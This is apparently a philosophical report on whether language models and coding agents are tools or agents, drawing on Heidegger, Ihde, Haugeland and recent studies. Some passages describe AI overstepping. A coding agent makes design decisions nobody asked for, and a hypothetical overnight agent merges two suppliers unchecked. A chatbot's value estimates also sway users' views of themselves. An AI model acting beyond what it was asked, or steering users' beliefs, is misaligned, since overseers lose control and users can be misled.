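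## Is an AI system itself a tool for the people who use it?

When a bookkeeper asks a language model what her firm owes for March, she uses the model, which in turn uses a spreadsheet tool. At first, it seems easy to say whether the model is equipment for her.

Holtgrave's 2025 essay *An Agent or a Tool?* uses Heidegger to argue that a thing is a tool because of its place among other equipment. A program that suggests diagnoses is a tool because doctors need a diagnosis to choose a treatment, however complicated the program's inner workings are. A thing's properties don't make it a tool, because a flower also has a size and a colour but isn't for anything. Use doesn't settle the question either, since an unsold hammer is already a hammer, and people also open beer bottles with hammers.

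By that standard the model is clearly one of the bookkeeper's tools. It might also be an agent, just as a labourer on a building site is both a tool and an agent. Holtgrave therefore defends the stronger view that when a person is also involved, it is better to describe an AI system only as a tool.

### The toaster and the robot painter

Holtgrave accepts that somebody could define "agent" to include AI systems, but thinks they should also show that calling the machine an agent describes what happened better than naming only the person does.

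Suppose a painter puts bread in a toaster. We can say that the toaster toasted the bread, but "the painter toasted the bread" leaves nothing out. If someone burns his hair trying to dry it with the toaster, it happened because he didn't know what a toaster was for, and the toaster's agency is a bad explanation.

The painter then buys a robot that paints on command. It draws a single line just as he wants, but it often fails at a whole picture. Over time he learns to give more exact commands and learns what to expect from the robot. At the gallery, two visitors complain that a robot made the painting. The painter disagrees, because painting "by himself" has always meant painting with whatever tools painters use. Holtgrave thinks the visitors would have to agree with the painter if they knew the robot as well as he does. They would then blame any flaw in the picture on the painter's handling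 of the robot. On this view, people often speak of a machine's agency because they lack practical knowledge, and a machine that fails to do what its user wants isn't necessarily acting on wants of its own.

Holtgrave argues that users can master a neural network in this way even if nobody can follow what goes on inside it, just as a photographer learns what a camera can do without knowing all its physics. Holtgrave adds that researchers may yet learn to explain these networks. Unlike a camera, an image generator gives different results for the same request, but this need not make it a second agent, since someone who throws dice can also intend to leave a result to chance while being the only agent involved.

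This is convincing for image generators. Holtgrave compares someone who types one line and dislikes the picture to someone who makes a single brush stroke and expects a painting. But the painter directs the robot closely and could have drawn its lines himself.

### A job that runs overnight

Holtgrave had the systems of 2025 in mind, but says in a note that much of the argument should also hold for more powerful ones. Suppose the owner of a small firm, who can't program, asks a coding agent one evening to move ten years of accounts into new software. The agent works for six hours, and the owner sees the result the next morning. In that time it writes and tests several thousand lines of code, and merges two suppliers called Hill & Sons because their bank details match.

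The owner couldn't have carried out her own instructions, but that alone doesn't make the system more than a tool. A crane operator can't lift a steel beam by hand either. *More than a tool* (Vacura, 2025) describes an experienced operator who attends to the point where the load hangs, not to the levers. The operator decides at every moment where the load goes, whereas the owner decided only what the finished job should be.

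With experience, a user may learn which jobs the agent does well and what to check afterwards. Holtgrave would presumably count this as practical knowledge, since such knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. But a manager can know the same things about a trusted accountant, who is still an agent. So a user's mastery can't by itself remove the need for a second agent in the description.

Holtgrave says of the labourer that the employer's lack of practical knowledge couldn't plausibly explain a failed construction. Sometimes it could, for example if a foreman sent a plasterer to do the wiring. If the labourer is still an agent in that case, something other than the employer's ignorance makes him one, and we would need to know whether the coding agent has it too.

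The merged suppliers are a harder case for Holtgrave. "The owner handled the tool badly" explains little, because she didn't know there were two suppliers with the same name. She can work out what else to check from "The agent took them for one firm because their bank details matched." An engineer who knew the system thoroughly would probably give that explanation too. So the description of the system as an agent is the better one here, which is the test Holtgrave sets. It doesn't follow that the system is a subject or that it bears responsibility for merging the suppliers.

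*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* distinguishes instruments, which take skill and whose workings the user can understand, from devices, which deliver a result while hiding how they produce it. A fireplace is an instrument because it takes effort to use, while central heating is a device that delivers warmth at the turn of a dial. The terms describe a person's relation to a technology, so the same car can be an instrument for the mechanic who restored it and a device for most drivers. Holtgrave's painter has made the robot an instrument. The owner uses the coding agent as a device, though a programmer who read all its code might use it as an instrument. The essay points out that people treat other people as devices too, as when they order next-day delivery without a thought for the workers. Using something as a device therefore doesn't show whether an agent produced the result.

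### Does the alignment problem go away?

Shakeri holds that a model's own use of tools is present-at-hand, but proposes that people should treat the model itself as ready-to-hand equipment. The human supplies the purpose and the stakes, because a human will live with the consequences, and the machine supplies logic and computation. On this view, people should treat a model's false statement as a calibration error for engineers to fix rather than a lie.

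Shakeri claims that this dissolves "pseudo-problems" such as the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and value. Shakeri argues that nobody has to make a calculator care about human values, and that turning values into optimisation targets misunderstands what values are. On this view, engineers should instead calibrate the instrument to serve the particular person responsible for using it.

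But a system can pursue a badly specified objective whether or not we call it a tool, as Shakeri's own examples show. A hospital program that optimises for lower costs denies care to expensive patients. A policing program that maximises arrests sends more officers to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. A recommendation system that maximises engagement promotes outrage because it gets the most clicks. Shakeri agrees that these objectives were misspecified, but thinks the deeper problem is that the system can't question them. On either explanation, the people who ran these systems were using them as equipment and had already supplied their purpose.

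The proposal removes the idea of alignment as the moral education of a machine. It keeps the task of making a system reliably do what its user means, but calls this calibration. Human stakes don't guarantee a good purpose. In the hospital example, an administrator may choose the objective while the patients live with the consequences.

Shakeri also says that decisions with irreversible consequences must always involve a human who can suffer from being wrong. In the other half of the proposal, the machine is at its best when its user stops noticing it, as with a hammer. These two ideas fit together poorly, because someone who has to catch a system's mistakes must keep watching it.

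### Can a system that answers back go unnoticed?

Wheeler, who defended action-oriented representations against Dreyfus, addresses this conflict in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* by separating two meanings of "transparent". In one, a device is transparent to anyone who understands how it works. In the other, which comes from the phenomenologists, it is transparent to a skilled user who focuses on the task rather than the device. A driver may stop noticing a gearbox she couldn't explain, and a technician may have to keep attending to a machine even though he understands every part of it.

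Wheeler concludes that at least some smart machines may become transparent, meaning that their users stop noticing them during use. The ability to classify and infer doesn't rule this out, because our brains do both all the time without our being aware of it. A phone is outside the body, unlike a brain, but so is a hammer, which can still withdraw from notice.

Wheeler's example of the danger is a supermarket trolley. Researchers had built one with a display in the handle that showed which of three health categories a product belonged to, and it changed what people bought. Wheeler imagines a version that uses a neural network and shows its classification as a colour. Such networks sometimes classify things in ways no person would. In one experiment, a network that had learned to recognise cars stopped recognising them after changes to the pictures that were too small for people to see. A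 shopper used to glancing at the colours would follow the network's odd classifications without realising it. In a supermarket, this would lead to a few unhealthy purchases, but the same thing could happen with a medical diagnosis.

Conversation may seem to prevent this. Wheeler discusses a 2020 study in which people without expertise in the data used a charting program while a conversational assistant, played by a hidden human, prompted them about which kind of chart to choose. He thinks the assistant was intrusive and may have helped by interrupting their smooth clicking.

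However, a system's replies don't always interrupt the user's work. People who talk through a good interpreter soon attend to each other rather than to the interpreter. Similarly, when the bookkeeper reads that the firm owes £18,400, she may think only about whether there is enough in the bank. She has to notice the words, whereas a carpenter needn't look at the hammer, but she can stop noticing the model that produced them. A system that replies can therefore withdraw from attention for as long as its answers seem right, but during that time she would also miss a believable wrong total.

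Wheeler's remedy is to design smart machines that work like road signs. A sign to Edinburgh Castle enters a driver's awareness without interrupting her driving, and if it points the wrong way she has a chance to notice. He sees the same quality in a gadget that clips onto a shopping trolley and shows a product's food miles as a row of lights, with a face that shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers said it didn't disturb them, though it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the face wasn't smiling. But the gadget gives one small piece of feedback at a time, and a sign like that can't do much for the owner whose coding agent made hundreds of decisions while she slept.

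### Four relations, sometimes in one morning

The American philosopher Don Ihde distinguished four ways people relate to technology, which gives a fuller account than the contrast between noticing and not noticing it. *Extended human agency* (Noller, 2024) summarises these four relations. The AI examples in the table are this report's additions.

| Relation | Ordinary example | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
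| Embodiment: a person perceives or acts through the technology | Glasses | A driver steers while software makes small corrections |
| Hermeneutic: a person reads the technology to learn about the world | A thermometer | A doctor reads a network's estimate that a scan shows a tumour |
| Alterity: a person deals with the technology as something other than themselves | A cash machine | A customer argues with a chatbot about a refund |
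| Background: the technology works around a person without becoming an object of attention | Central heating | A filter removes spam before anyone opens the inbox |

A programmer might have all four relations with a single model in one morning. It finishes her lines as she types and estimates how risky a change is, she debates a design with it, and it runs tests while she has lunch. "Tool" fits the first two relations better than the third.

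In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report a study of 22 people who chatted with a program called Day for a month. Users moved between relations with Day, which sometimes seemed to them like a companion and sometimes like a medium they were acting through. Half of them thought it had an agenda of its own. When the researchers then showed them the goals and strategies built into the program, all of them revised their view of Day, but they still said things like "Day wanted depth".

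Learning how Day worked didn't end the participants' talk of agency, but this is weaker evidence against Holtgrave than it first seems. They didn't have the painter's kind of knowledge, and Holtgrave's claim is about how we ought to describe such systems. The study does show that explaining a system to people won't be enough to make them treat it as a tool.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek went further than Ihde, arguing that technologies help shape what their users perceive, what they intend and even what they think is right. In another study by Yun and colleagues, for example, the program Day estimated people's values from their conversations, and the participants compared its estimates with their own answers to a questionnaire. Five of the 20 preferred Day's estimates. Some found its reasoning so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves.

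If Verbeek is right, Shakeri can't simply assign purposes to the human and computation to the machine, because the machine may affect which purposes the human has. Holtgrave's painter may likewise come to want the kinds of picture that the robot paints well. This doesn't make the robot an agent, since oil paint and canvas also influence what painters want, but calling it "only a tool" shouldn't imply that the user's intentions were complete before they used it.

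### Guide dogs and extensions

Several writers look for a position between tool and agent. Vacura sorts technologies into six stages according to how they mediate between people and the world. In the first four, hammers and sticks extend the limbs, levers and pulleys redirect force, cranes have their own source of power, and industrial robots follow rules that people wrote. He puts neural networks in a fifth stage because nobody can fully predict or explain what they do. The sixth stage, for conscious machines, is hypothetical.

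Vacura considers neural networks tools only in the way that dogs are. People train dogs for their own purposes but never control everything a dog does. Merleau-Ponty's blind man feels the kerb himself through his cane, but if he has a guide dog, the dog is the one that stops at the kerb, however well he knows it. A well-trained guide dog will also refuse to cross in front of a car. Vacura thinks a neural network could work like the cane if it anticipated what its user was trying to do and corrected the user's movements, but he expects users to notice a chatbot's independence most of the time.

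Vacura's fifth stage combines unpredictability with independence from the user, but either can occur without the other. Dice are unpredictable, though they aren't independent of anyone. A fourth-stage program that runs all night by fixed rules works without its user and is still predictable. A dog also has purposes of its own, such as getting food. A network's unpredictability is a reason to trust it less, but it doesn't give the network such purposes.

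Noller rejects the choice between tool and agent, and argues that none of Ihde's relations fits AI. Embodiment, the relation people have with their glasses, comes closest. But unlike glasses, AI is a process that people take part in, for instance by writing texts that later become training data. Noller therefore adds a fifth relation, the "extension relationship", in which AI extends human action. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) applies this relation to language models and concludes that responsibility lies in how people and AI systems work together, not in the machine.

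This describes the bookkeeper's case well, because her purpose guides the whole exchange. It is less clear whose action a recommendation system extends. Noller discusses critics who say that such accounts make technology sound too cooperative. Some point to the loss of skills and to people who are tempted by a device to act against their better judgment. Others point out that companies design many systems to serve interests that conflict with their users' own. Noller accepts these points, but they make the word "extension" harder to justify, since a system that keeps someone scrolling past midnight may be extending the company's purposes and undermining the user's.

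### When reliance is hard to undo

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, asks how much of a person's ability remains when they lose access to a tool. In his mathematical model, two quantities change over time. Competence, ι, is how well the person would do without the tool, from 0 to 1. Reliance, x, is the probability that the person hands a given step to the tool. The model describes the tool by its availability, a, and its transparency, τ, which is the share of its workings that a user could reconstruct in their head. A map is transparent in this sense, which is the first of Wheeler's two meanings, but satellite navigation isn't.

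dι/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − ι) − μxι

dx/dt = βaσ(ι_c − ι)(1 − x) − [α(1 − a) + ε]x

In the first equation, competence grows with the steps people do themselves, up to a ceiling set by the tool's transparency, and shrinks with the steps they hand over. In the second, reliance rises when the tool is available and competence has fallen below ι_c, the level at which handing over steps becomes tempting. The function σ makes that change abrupt. Reliance falls when the tool is unavailable, and a small decay also applies at all times. The remaining letters set how fast these changes happen.

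A person who hands over more steps loses competence, which makes handing over more tempting. With the settings Krakauer chose (a fully transparent tool and an availability of 0.6), the model has two stable states. In one, competence is 0.99 and the person hands over about one step in a hundred. In the other, competence is 0.19 and the person hands over more than three steps in four. Two people with the same tool can therefore end up in different states, depending on what they had learned before they got it.

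The competent and dependent states both exist while availability is between about 0.38 and 0.87. Above 0.87 the competent state disappears, and even a well-trained person becomes dependent. Making the tool slightly harder to get doesn't bring the skill back, because availability has to fall below about 0.38 first. These figures come from the model's settings, not from measurements of people. Krakauer concludes that children should learn arithmetic before they get calculators, and people should learn to program before they use coding agents.

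The model predicts that everyone who uses a sufficiently opaque tool loses the skill, however expert they were. This result comes partly from Krakauer's assumption that no one's competence starts above the tool's transparency. Under that assumption, an accountant with twenty years' experience would count as barely competent on the day she first opened an opaque program. A person who also learned from teachers, books or colleagues could do better than the model allows.

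The data support some parts of the model much better than others. Krakauer fits the model's rate of decay to a review of 53 studies of unused skills, and finds a half-life of about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones. Airline pilots' manual flying depends more on recent practice than on total experience. People who used satellite navigation more lost more spatial memory over three years, although they hadn't started with a worse sense of direction. For language models, he cites weaker brain connectivity in people writing with one, and lower self-reported critical thinking among people who use AI more.

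All this fits the claim that practice builds skill and disuse erodes it, but a gradual decline with no threshold would fit that claim too. Krakauer calls the evidence for two stable states indirect and proposes an experiment that would raise a tool's availability and then lower it again for the same people. If he is right, they should regain their competence only when availability falls well below the level at which they lost it.

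The two equations leave the choice of goal with the human, so Krakauer argues separately that agency can shift to the tool. He defines the agent as whichever party holds the "policy", meaning that it chooses the goal and the next step. When the goal is uncertain, and the tool matches the human in memory and operations but is better at policy, the tool would reach the goal sooner. Krakauer gives the policy to the faster party, so the tool becomes the agent and the human becomes its instrument. He argues that the human can't take the role back because the tool's model is too large for anyone to learn.

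That rule equates planning better with being in charge, but a managing director whose assistant plans better than she does may still decide what the company is for. The owner of the small firm could likewise look at the new accounts and restore the old ones. Krakauer cites no data on this shift, and measuring lost skill wouldn't provide any, since someone who can't navigate without a satellite still chooses where to drive.

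### What engineers say about working with agents

Yun and colleagues asked software engineers who has the authority to make decisions when they work with an AI agent, and who is accountable for the reasons behind those decisions. Five senior engineers helped choose a realistic debugging task. Ten junior engineers then did it with Cursor, a coding tool with an AI agent, and five other senior engineers reviewed the junior engineers' code and prompts.

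The engineers treated coding agents as collaborators that seem to reason and decide. They were torn between fearing that the agents would replace them and idealising the agents as all-knowing black boxes. Yun and colleagues call the agent a "quasi-coworker" because it can make design decisions about a company's software without anyone explicitly asking it to. Some junior engineers felt like frauds when they relied on code an agent had written.

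This was a small study from the summer of 2025, and such impressions may change as people get used to newer agents. It still bears on whether engineers encounter the agents as ready-to-hand, because a carpenter doesn't feel like a fraud for using a hammer. Holtgrave could answer that the engineers hadn't yet mastered a new tool, but professional programmers are among the people most likely to have the practical knowledge he asks for.

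The researchers propose that colleagues review an engineer's requests to the agent along with the finished code. A reviewer could then see which decisions the engineer made and which the agent made unasked. They don't yet know whether such reviews would help junior engineers keep learning or just add paperwork.

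## Does the account of tool use require a subject?

A programmer can encounter a coding agent as a tool, a colleague or a nuisance, because she has a point of view from which it shows up as one of these. It is much less clear that a test shows up as anything for the agent that runs it. If it doesn't, perhaps Heidegger's and Merleau-Ponty's accounts don't apply to the agent as a user of tools, however well the agent works.

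We can set this objection out in four steps:

1. To use something as equipment is to encounter it in a certain way, for example as ready-to-hand.
2. Only a subject encounters anything.
3. So only a subject uses anything as equipment.
4. So anyone who says that a machine uses equipment must either credit the machine with being a subject or mean something by "equipment" that involves no encountering, which drops what made the account phenomenological.

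The first premise roughly describes what phenomenologists do. Gutierrez, for example, chose phenomenology to study how people incorporate computers because it "deals with the structures of experience". To support the second, an objector can cite Heidegger's remark that hardness and resistance show themselves only to Dasein or to something living. The objection applies to machines as users of equipment, but not as equipment for people.

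If we explain acting as what a subject does with equipment, for the sake of some way of living, we can't describe an agent that isn't a subject. We would have to say either that the coding agent that moved ten years of accounts overnight was a subject, or that nothing acted after the owner went to bed. The account's inability to describe agents without experience wouldn't show that there are none, and theories of agency that don't start from experience may describe them better.

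### Four meanings of "subject"

The word "subject" can mean at least four things here: a being that has experience, one that has a first-person point of view, one to whom things matter, or one that answers to norms, meaning that it can get things wrong in a way that others can hold against it. These senses are easy to confuse because a healthy adult is a subject in all four, but something can be a subject in one sense and not in another. A newborn baby has experiences but doesn't answer to norms. A company answers to norms, since a court can fine it for breaking a contract, but few people think that it feels anything. Pengi has a sort of point of view, because it picks out bees by their relation to the penguin, but hardly anyone would say that a sting matters to it.

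| A subject is a being that... | In the workshop | Which premise this supports |
|---|---|---|
| has experience | The carpenter feels the jolt of each blow | Premise 2, because nothing shows up for a thing that experiences nothing |
| has a first-person point of view | The hammer is to her left and within her reach | Premise 2, because whoever encounters a thing does so from somewhere |
| has things matter to it | A bent nail is a setback for her | Premise 1, because a hammer is for a job that someone has a reason to do |
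| answers to norms | She can use a chisel wrongly, and a colleague can tell her so | Premise 1, because equipment has proper uses |

The argument works only if "encounter" means the same in both premises. Its meaning changes if someone accepts the first premise because equipment has proper uses, but accepts the second because a thing without experience encounters nothing. In that case, the premises don't show that a machine needs experience to use a tool.

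If the argument is about experience throughout, the second premise is nearly true by definition and the first needs defending. The first premise is plausible for Merleau-Ponty's blind man, whose cane is interesting because he feels the kerb at its tip. It is less obvious for Heidegger's hammer, which the carpenter hardly notices while she works. An objector can answer that she does experience the boards and nails, and that the hammer affects how she experiences them. That seems right about the carpenter, but it doesn't yet show that anything without such experience would be failing to use the hammer as equipment.

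If a subject is something with a point of view, the objection becomes weaker, because programmers already know how to build a system that represents things by how they relate to the system itself. If a subject is something to which things matter, the premise that the account requires a subject is strong, and the dispute is about whether anything can be at stake for a machine. If a subject is something bound by norms, the dispute is about whether a machine can do something wrong rather than merely malfunction.

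### The stone, the lizard and the machine

Objectors often draw their evidence from Heidegger's winter 1929–30 lecture course. *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*, the text of that course, compares three theses: the stone is worldless, the animal is poor in world, and man is world-forming.

A stone on a path presses on the earth, but in Heidegger's view it doesn't touch the earth as a hand touches someone's head. If we throw it into a ditch, it lies where it lands. Nothing around the stone is accessible to it, and this isn't a defect, because a stone couldn't have such access. A lizard basking on a rock, by contrast, sought the rock out and will look for it again if we move the lizard away. But Heidegger denies that the lizard knows the rock as a rock. He suggests crossing out the word "rock" when we say what the lizard is lying on, to mark that something is there for the lizard, but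 not as the thing we know. To a beetle climbing a blade of grass, the blade is a beetle-path and has no connection with the hay that a farmer will feed to a cow.

Heidegger thinks that people have access to things as things, and he makes this "as" central to his concept of world. *The Thematic Exposition of the Problem of World*, a later chapter of the same course, adds that someone who encounters a thing as something can let it be or decline to let it be, and that only a being with the character of a self can take such a stance. Heidegger calls this way of relating to things comportment and distinguishes it from the behaviour of animals. He doubts, for example, that a dog running up the stairs with us relates to them as stairs.

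Heidegger warns against treating the three theses as a ranking. A falcon sees better than we do, a dog smells better, and an amoeba is as complete an animal as an elephant. "Poor" means deprived of something, which is why he says, awkwardly, that the animal both has and doesn't have a world. In his earlier lectures, *Phenomenological Interpretations of Kant's Critique of Pure Reason*, he had already said that animals aren't simply there in the way rocks are, but don't relate to a world as people do either.

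The lectures support a version of the second premise in which encountering something means relating to it as something, but not the version about experience. The lizard very probably has experiences, and Heidegger still wouldn't say that it uses the rock as equipment, so for him experience isn't enough. He doesn't argue here that it is necessary, and when he explains what animals can do, he tells his students to set aside any idea of consciousness or soul.

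Heidegger says that equipment, including machines, is neither simply worldless like the stone nor poor in world like the animal. He says such things are "worldless, yet as worldless belong to world", because only beings who form a world can produce them. His examples of machines include a typewriter, a motorbike and an aeroplane. Shakeri cites the same work for the claim that the machine is "fundamentally world-less", as if Heidegger had put it in the same category as the stone.

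The second half of the formula matters for a language model. A typewriter belongs to our world because people made it for writing. A language model also belongs to it as something people made for a purpose, but it contains much of what people have written about their world too. Ackermann and Emanuilov point out that for Heidegger language brings out distinctions that matter to people, rather than labelling things that are already there, so words and the world share one web of significance. A model that learned from those words therefore belongs to the world more intimately than any typewriter does. Belonging to a world is still different from having one, just as a diary belongs to its owner's life more intimately than her shoes do without living any of that life.

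Heidegger says that his thesis "the animal is poor in world" isn't a result of zoology and that zoology presupposes something of the kind. He admits that he is reasoning in a circle and thinks that philosophy has to. This may be a good way to clarify what we mean by a world, but it means that his theses can't serve as independent evidence that some new kind of thing lacks one. Heidegger didn't keep to the theses himself, and in later writings he gave stones and animals a part in how a world comes about.

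### Ready for writing, able to see

The lectures contain a second contrast that bears on machines, between tools and organs. Heidegger thinks it is a mistake to call the eye a tool for seeing, even though an eye is for seeing as a pen is for writing. The pen has what he calls readiness, meaning that its maker has finished it and anyone can use it, but it can't write. Seeing requires a capacity. An eye on a dish lacks that capacity too, because the whole animal does the seeing. He concludes that the animal's capacity has the organ, whereas we would normally say that the organ has the capacity.

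Heidegger's best evidence comes from single-celled animals. Some of them form a mouth around a piece of food, and the mouth becomes a stomach, then an intestine, then an outlet, and finally disappears. The ability to digest exists before any of these organs and produces them in the right order. A hammer, by comparison, gets its usefulness from a maker's plan, and someone has to pick it up. In *Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*, Heidegger writes that the being of the hammer is "not an urge toward hammering", whereas a capacity pushes towards its own exercise.

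A trained language model is like equipment in that it does nothing until somebody sends it text, and it has no drive towards being used. But it fits the description of equipment less well than a motorbike does, because engineers don't build and install its individual parts, such as one for reading error messages. Instead, training strengthens whatever internal arrangements help the network predict text, so a general demand comes first and the parts that meet it come later. Heidegger found a similar order in single-celled animals, except that the network's demand comes from the engineers.

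In *Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*, Heidegger also lists plainer differences between machines and organisms. A machine needs a builder and an operator, can't stop or change its operation by itself, and has to be repaired by someone else. An organism regulates and renews itself, within limits. A thermostat already blurs the difference in self-regulation, and a coding agent that finds and fixes a fault in its own software blurs the difference in repair. Heidegger would probably not have minded, because he rests the distinction on drive. He warns that people who rest it on facts like these tend to look for a hidden vital force to explain them.

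Heidegger makes a much stronger claim about drive. He says that no mathematics could express its structure, even in principle. If he is right, no neural network could have a drive, since a neural network is a piece of mathematics that a computer carries out. But he gives little argument for the claim. Freeman attempted roughly what Heidegger ruled out when he built his model of the hungry rabbit. To dismiss that model, we would need a reason to think it captures only the rabbit's movements and not its drive.

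### Is Dasein a subject?

Heidegger attacked the idea of the subject for much of his career, so a defender of machines might say that the objection relies on a notion he rejected. In the 1929–30 lectures, he criticizes a view he traces to Descartes, that a human being is first of all a consciousness, certain of itself and cut off from everything else, which then has to find a way to reach other people. He says that anyone who starts from this view cannot understand Dasein. For him, being with others and being among things come first.

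This reply is correct as far as it goes, and it counts against one version of the objection. If "subject" means an inner consciousness that receives impressions and works out what they stand for, then Heidegger doesn't think even a carpenter needs to be one to use a hammer.

Replacing "subject" with "Dasein" does not help the case for machines, however. The second premise becomes the claim that only Dasein encounters anything as equipment. This makes it harder for a machine to qualify, because it would need a world, a self and an existence that is an issue for it. The defender also loses the easiest way to count a machine as a user, which was to show that it had some minimal experience.

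The reply doesn't work for Merleau-Ponty either. He also rejects the detached Cartesian mind, but he keeps the word "subject." In a passage that Beckmann and colleagues quote, he says that a habit such as using a cane expresses the "organic relation between the subject and the world." His subject is a living body with skills. Someone who rejects Descartes and wants to apply Merleau-Ponty's account to a robot still has to explain how the robot's body could be lived in that sense.

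### Taking part in a way of living

In *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982), the American philosopher John Haugeland offers a less restrictive reading of Dasein. He imagines a community of creatures who are conformists by nature, who tend to do what their neighbours do and correct those who do otherwise. He assumes that they can tell one situation from another and can change each other's behaviour more or less permanently, but not that they think, reason or speak. Under this pressure their ways of behaving bunch together, much as sociable grazing animals form herds. Each bunch is a norm, and nobody needs to have agreed to it or to benefit from it.

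The norms depend on one another. Suppose that nobody had ever written down the rules of chess, and players only corrected each other's moves. They would still have to treat the same piece as the king when moving it, protecting it and castling, and being the king would mean playing that role. Haugeland thinks a screwdriver is likewise defined by its role among screws, boards and glue. This explains why a screwdriver has a proper use. Someone who carves graffiti into a subway wall with it is misusing it, even if the graffiti turns out well. An ape can reach bananas with a stick, but it can't use the stick properly or improperly.

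On this reading, Dasein is the whole pattern of norms, roles and institutions that such a community sustains. Haugeland counts chemistry, Christmas and Cincinnati as Dasein. An individual person is a "case" of it, as a single game is a case of baseball. *Dasein Disclosed*, a review of his collected papers on Heidegger in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that to see a hammer or a pawn is above all to recognise what to do with it against the background of these norms.

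Haugeland doesn't list experience among the requirements, so we can ask whether a machine could be a case of Dasein. The answer depends on what counts as one member of the community. Haugeland imagines a community whose members are beehives. Suppose a bee visits a forbidden flower, and stinging any bee in its hive discourages whatever the other bees in the hive have recently been doing. The neighbours can then keep the hive in line by stinging whichever bee is closest, so it makes sense to hold the whole hive to account for the visit, rather than the bee that made it. He calls the hive a unit of accountability because it takes the punishment and learns from its mistakes.

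A language model has a similar structure. Thousands of people may be talking to the same trained network, each in a separate conversation. If the bookkeeper tells the model that it should have used the Gross column, it will correct itself, but only for the rest of that conversation unless some software stores the correction. If the developer collects many such complaints and trains the network on them, its behaviour changes in every later conversation. So the unit that "takes the heat", in Haugeland's phrase, would be the trained network and not the assistant that the bookkeeper was talking to.

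But people also adjust things that they don't hold to account. Haugeland says that we never censure equipment, no matter how badly it performs. Retraining a model therefore counts as holding it to account only if it is more like correcting an apprentice than sharpening a chisel.

*Chatting with Bots* (2024) describes a similar dispute about assertion. Some philosophers hold that only something that others can sanction for breaking the norms of assertion can assert anything. The paper challenges versions of this test that are easy to pass with the example of a thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. The thermometer meets some of the proposed conditions, but it is hard to believe that anyone who presses the button is sanctioning it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a negative conclusion about language models on related grounds. It draws on the philosopher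 Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment, and that speakers keep score of their own and others' commitments. The paper argues that people keep score in response to what a model writes, but that the model keeps no score itself.

That last claim is too hasty. A model reviewing a programmer's code will report that a function fails when a list is empty, withdraw the criticism when the programmer shows it a test, and object later if she relies on a claim she has already given up. It keeps track of who has claimed what and who was entitled to claim it. If this isn't scorekeeping, the reason must be that the model lacks accountability, which the paper also requires. The thermometer lacks both scorekeeping and accountability, since it doesn't correct anyone or treat its own readings as open to challenge.

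A language model, then, comes surprisingly close to meeting Haugeland's criteria. It learns the norms of carpentry or bookkeeping from what people write. It corrects people who break them, and they often change what they do in response. Its behaviour changes when developers train it on people's judgments, and Haugeland compares the pressure conformists put on each other with reinforcement and punishment.

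Haugeland's account is hardest to apply to models where it describes being a whole person. He imagines a chess device that finds a strong move in any position but has no overall sense of trying to win, so its moves don't add up to a game. Likewise, roles don't add up to a life unless someone tries to make them fit together. A priest who falls in love can attend to whichever demand is more pressing that day, or can face the conflict and leave the priesthood. A model also has to deal with conflicting demands, for instance when a developer's instructions forbid what a user asks for. It settles them case by case, according to priorities that came from training. The outside origin of these priorities doesn't set models apart, because Haugeland thinks people get all their roles from the community too. But a model usually can't give up one role in the light of another and stay changed, since the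 next conversation starts from the same point as this one. Software that let it carry such decisions forward would remove part of that difficulty.

Haugeland's reading preserves the difference between a tool and a useful stick and explains it by something we can observe, but the explanation leaves out the carpenter's experience. His reading may also be less faithful to Heidegger, who says that Dasein is in each case mine. Most interpreters take "Dasein" to refer to individual people. Haugeland, who called his own reading "non-standard and rather free-wheeling", takes "mine" to mean that each of us is accountable for what we do.

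A further problem seems to have troubled Haugeland later. If a community's norms settle what things are, it is hard to see how the whole community could be wrong about them. According to *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of Dasein*, he came to fear that his early papers pushed Heidegger towards this kind of idealism. The problem matters in practice for machines, because a user of equipment has to be answerable to the things themselves as well as to the community's norms. A model that answered exactly as most people would could still give the bookkeeper the wrong total, because the right total depends on the invoices.

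### Rocks and pitchforks

Harman (2002), in *Tool-Being*, rejects the second premise more drastically. On his reading, readiness-to-hand has nothing in particular to do with people, skills or even tools. It means that whatever deals with an object never encounters all of it. Neither a carpenter swinging a hammer nor a physicist weighing it exhausts what the hammer is. Harman extends this to things without minds. When two rocks collide in space, each affects the other through only a few of its features, so each meets a "caricature" of the other. He concludes that humans, dogs and oak trees are on the same footing as pitchforks, windmills and atoms.

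Harman knows that Heidegger would have disagreed and says that this doesn't matter, because he wants to understand tools better than Heidegger did. Quoting the stone on the path would therefore not count against Harman. Wrathall describes Heidegger as a pluralist who held that there are several distinct ways of being, and Harman replaces these with a single contrast that applies to everything.

If he is right, the account can cover a machine whether or not it is a subject. A language model and its spreadsheet tool withdraw from each other as any two objects do. This description is useful because the model never receives the tool's code and so interacts with only a small part of the tool.

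Unfortunately, the same is true of the spreadsheet tool and the file, the file and the disk, and a hammer and the bench it lies on. Harman's reading removes the requirement of a human user, but it also removes the distinction between a user and a stone, so we can't use it to decide whether the model uses the tool as the carpenter uses the hammer. Harman says that rocks encounter each other only as present-at-hand, and that practical action gets no closer to the hidden reality of things than theory does. So anyone who used his book to show that a model's relation to its tools is merely present-at-hand would also have shown this of the carpenter's relation to the hammer.

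On Harman's reading, the experiments with faulty tools would also lose their connection with Heidegger. Harman insists that the tool analysis is not about the "ups and downs of human activity", and presumably it isn't about those of machines either. His theory of objects may be interesting, but it doesn't help answer a question about users.

### Keeping the roles and dropping the experience

The remaining reply accepts the second half of the dilemma in step 4. On a functional reading, a tool is ready-to-hand for a system when it affects the system's work only through what it contributes to the task. It becomes unready-to-hand when its other features begin to matter while the task stays the same. This definition doesn't mention experience. The proposed test with the stick that swivels in a robot's gripper relies on this kind of reading, as does any claim that a machine shares the structure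 of skilled use without being a literal instance of it.

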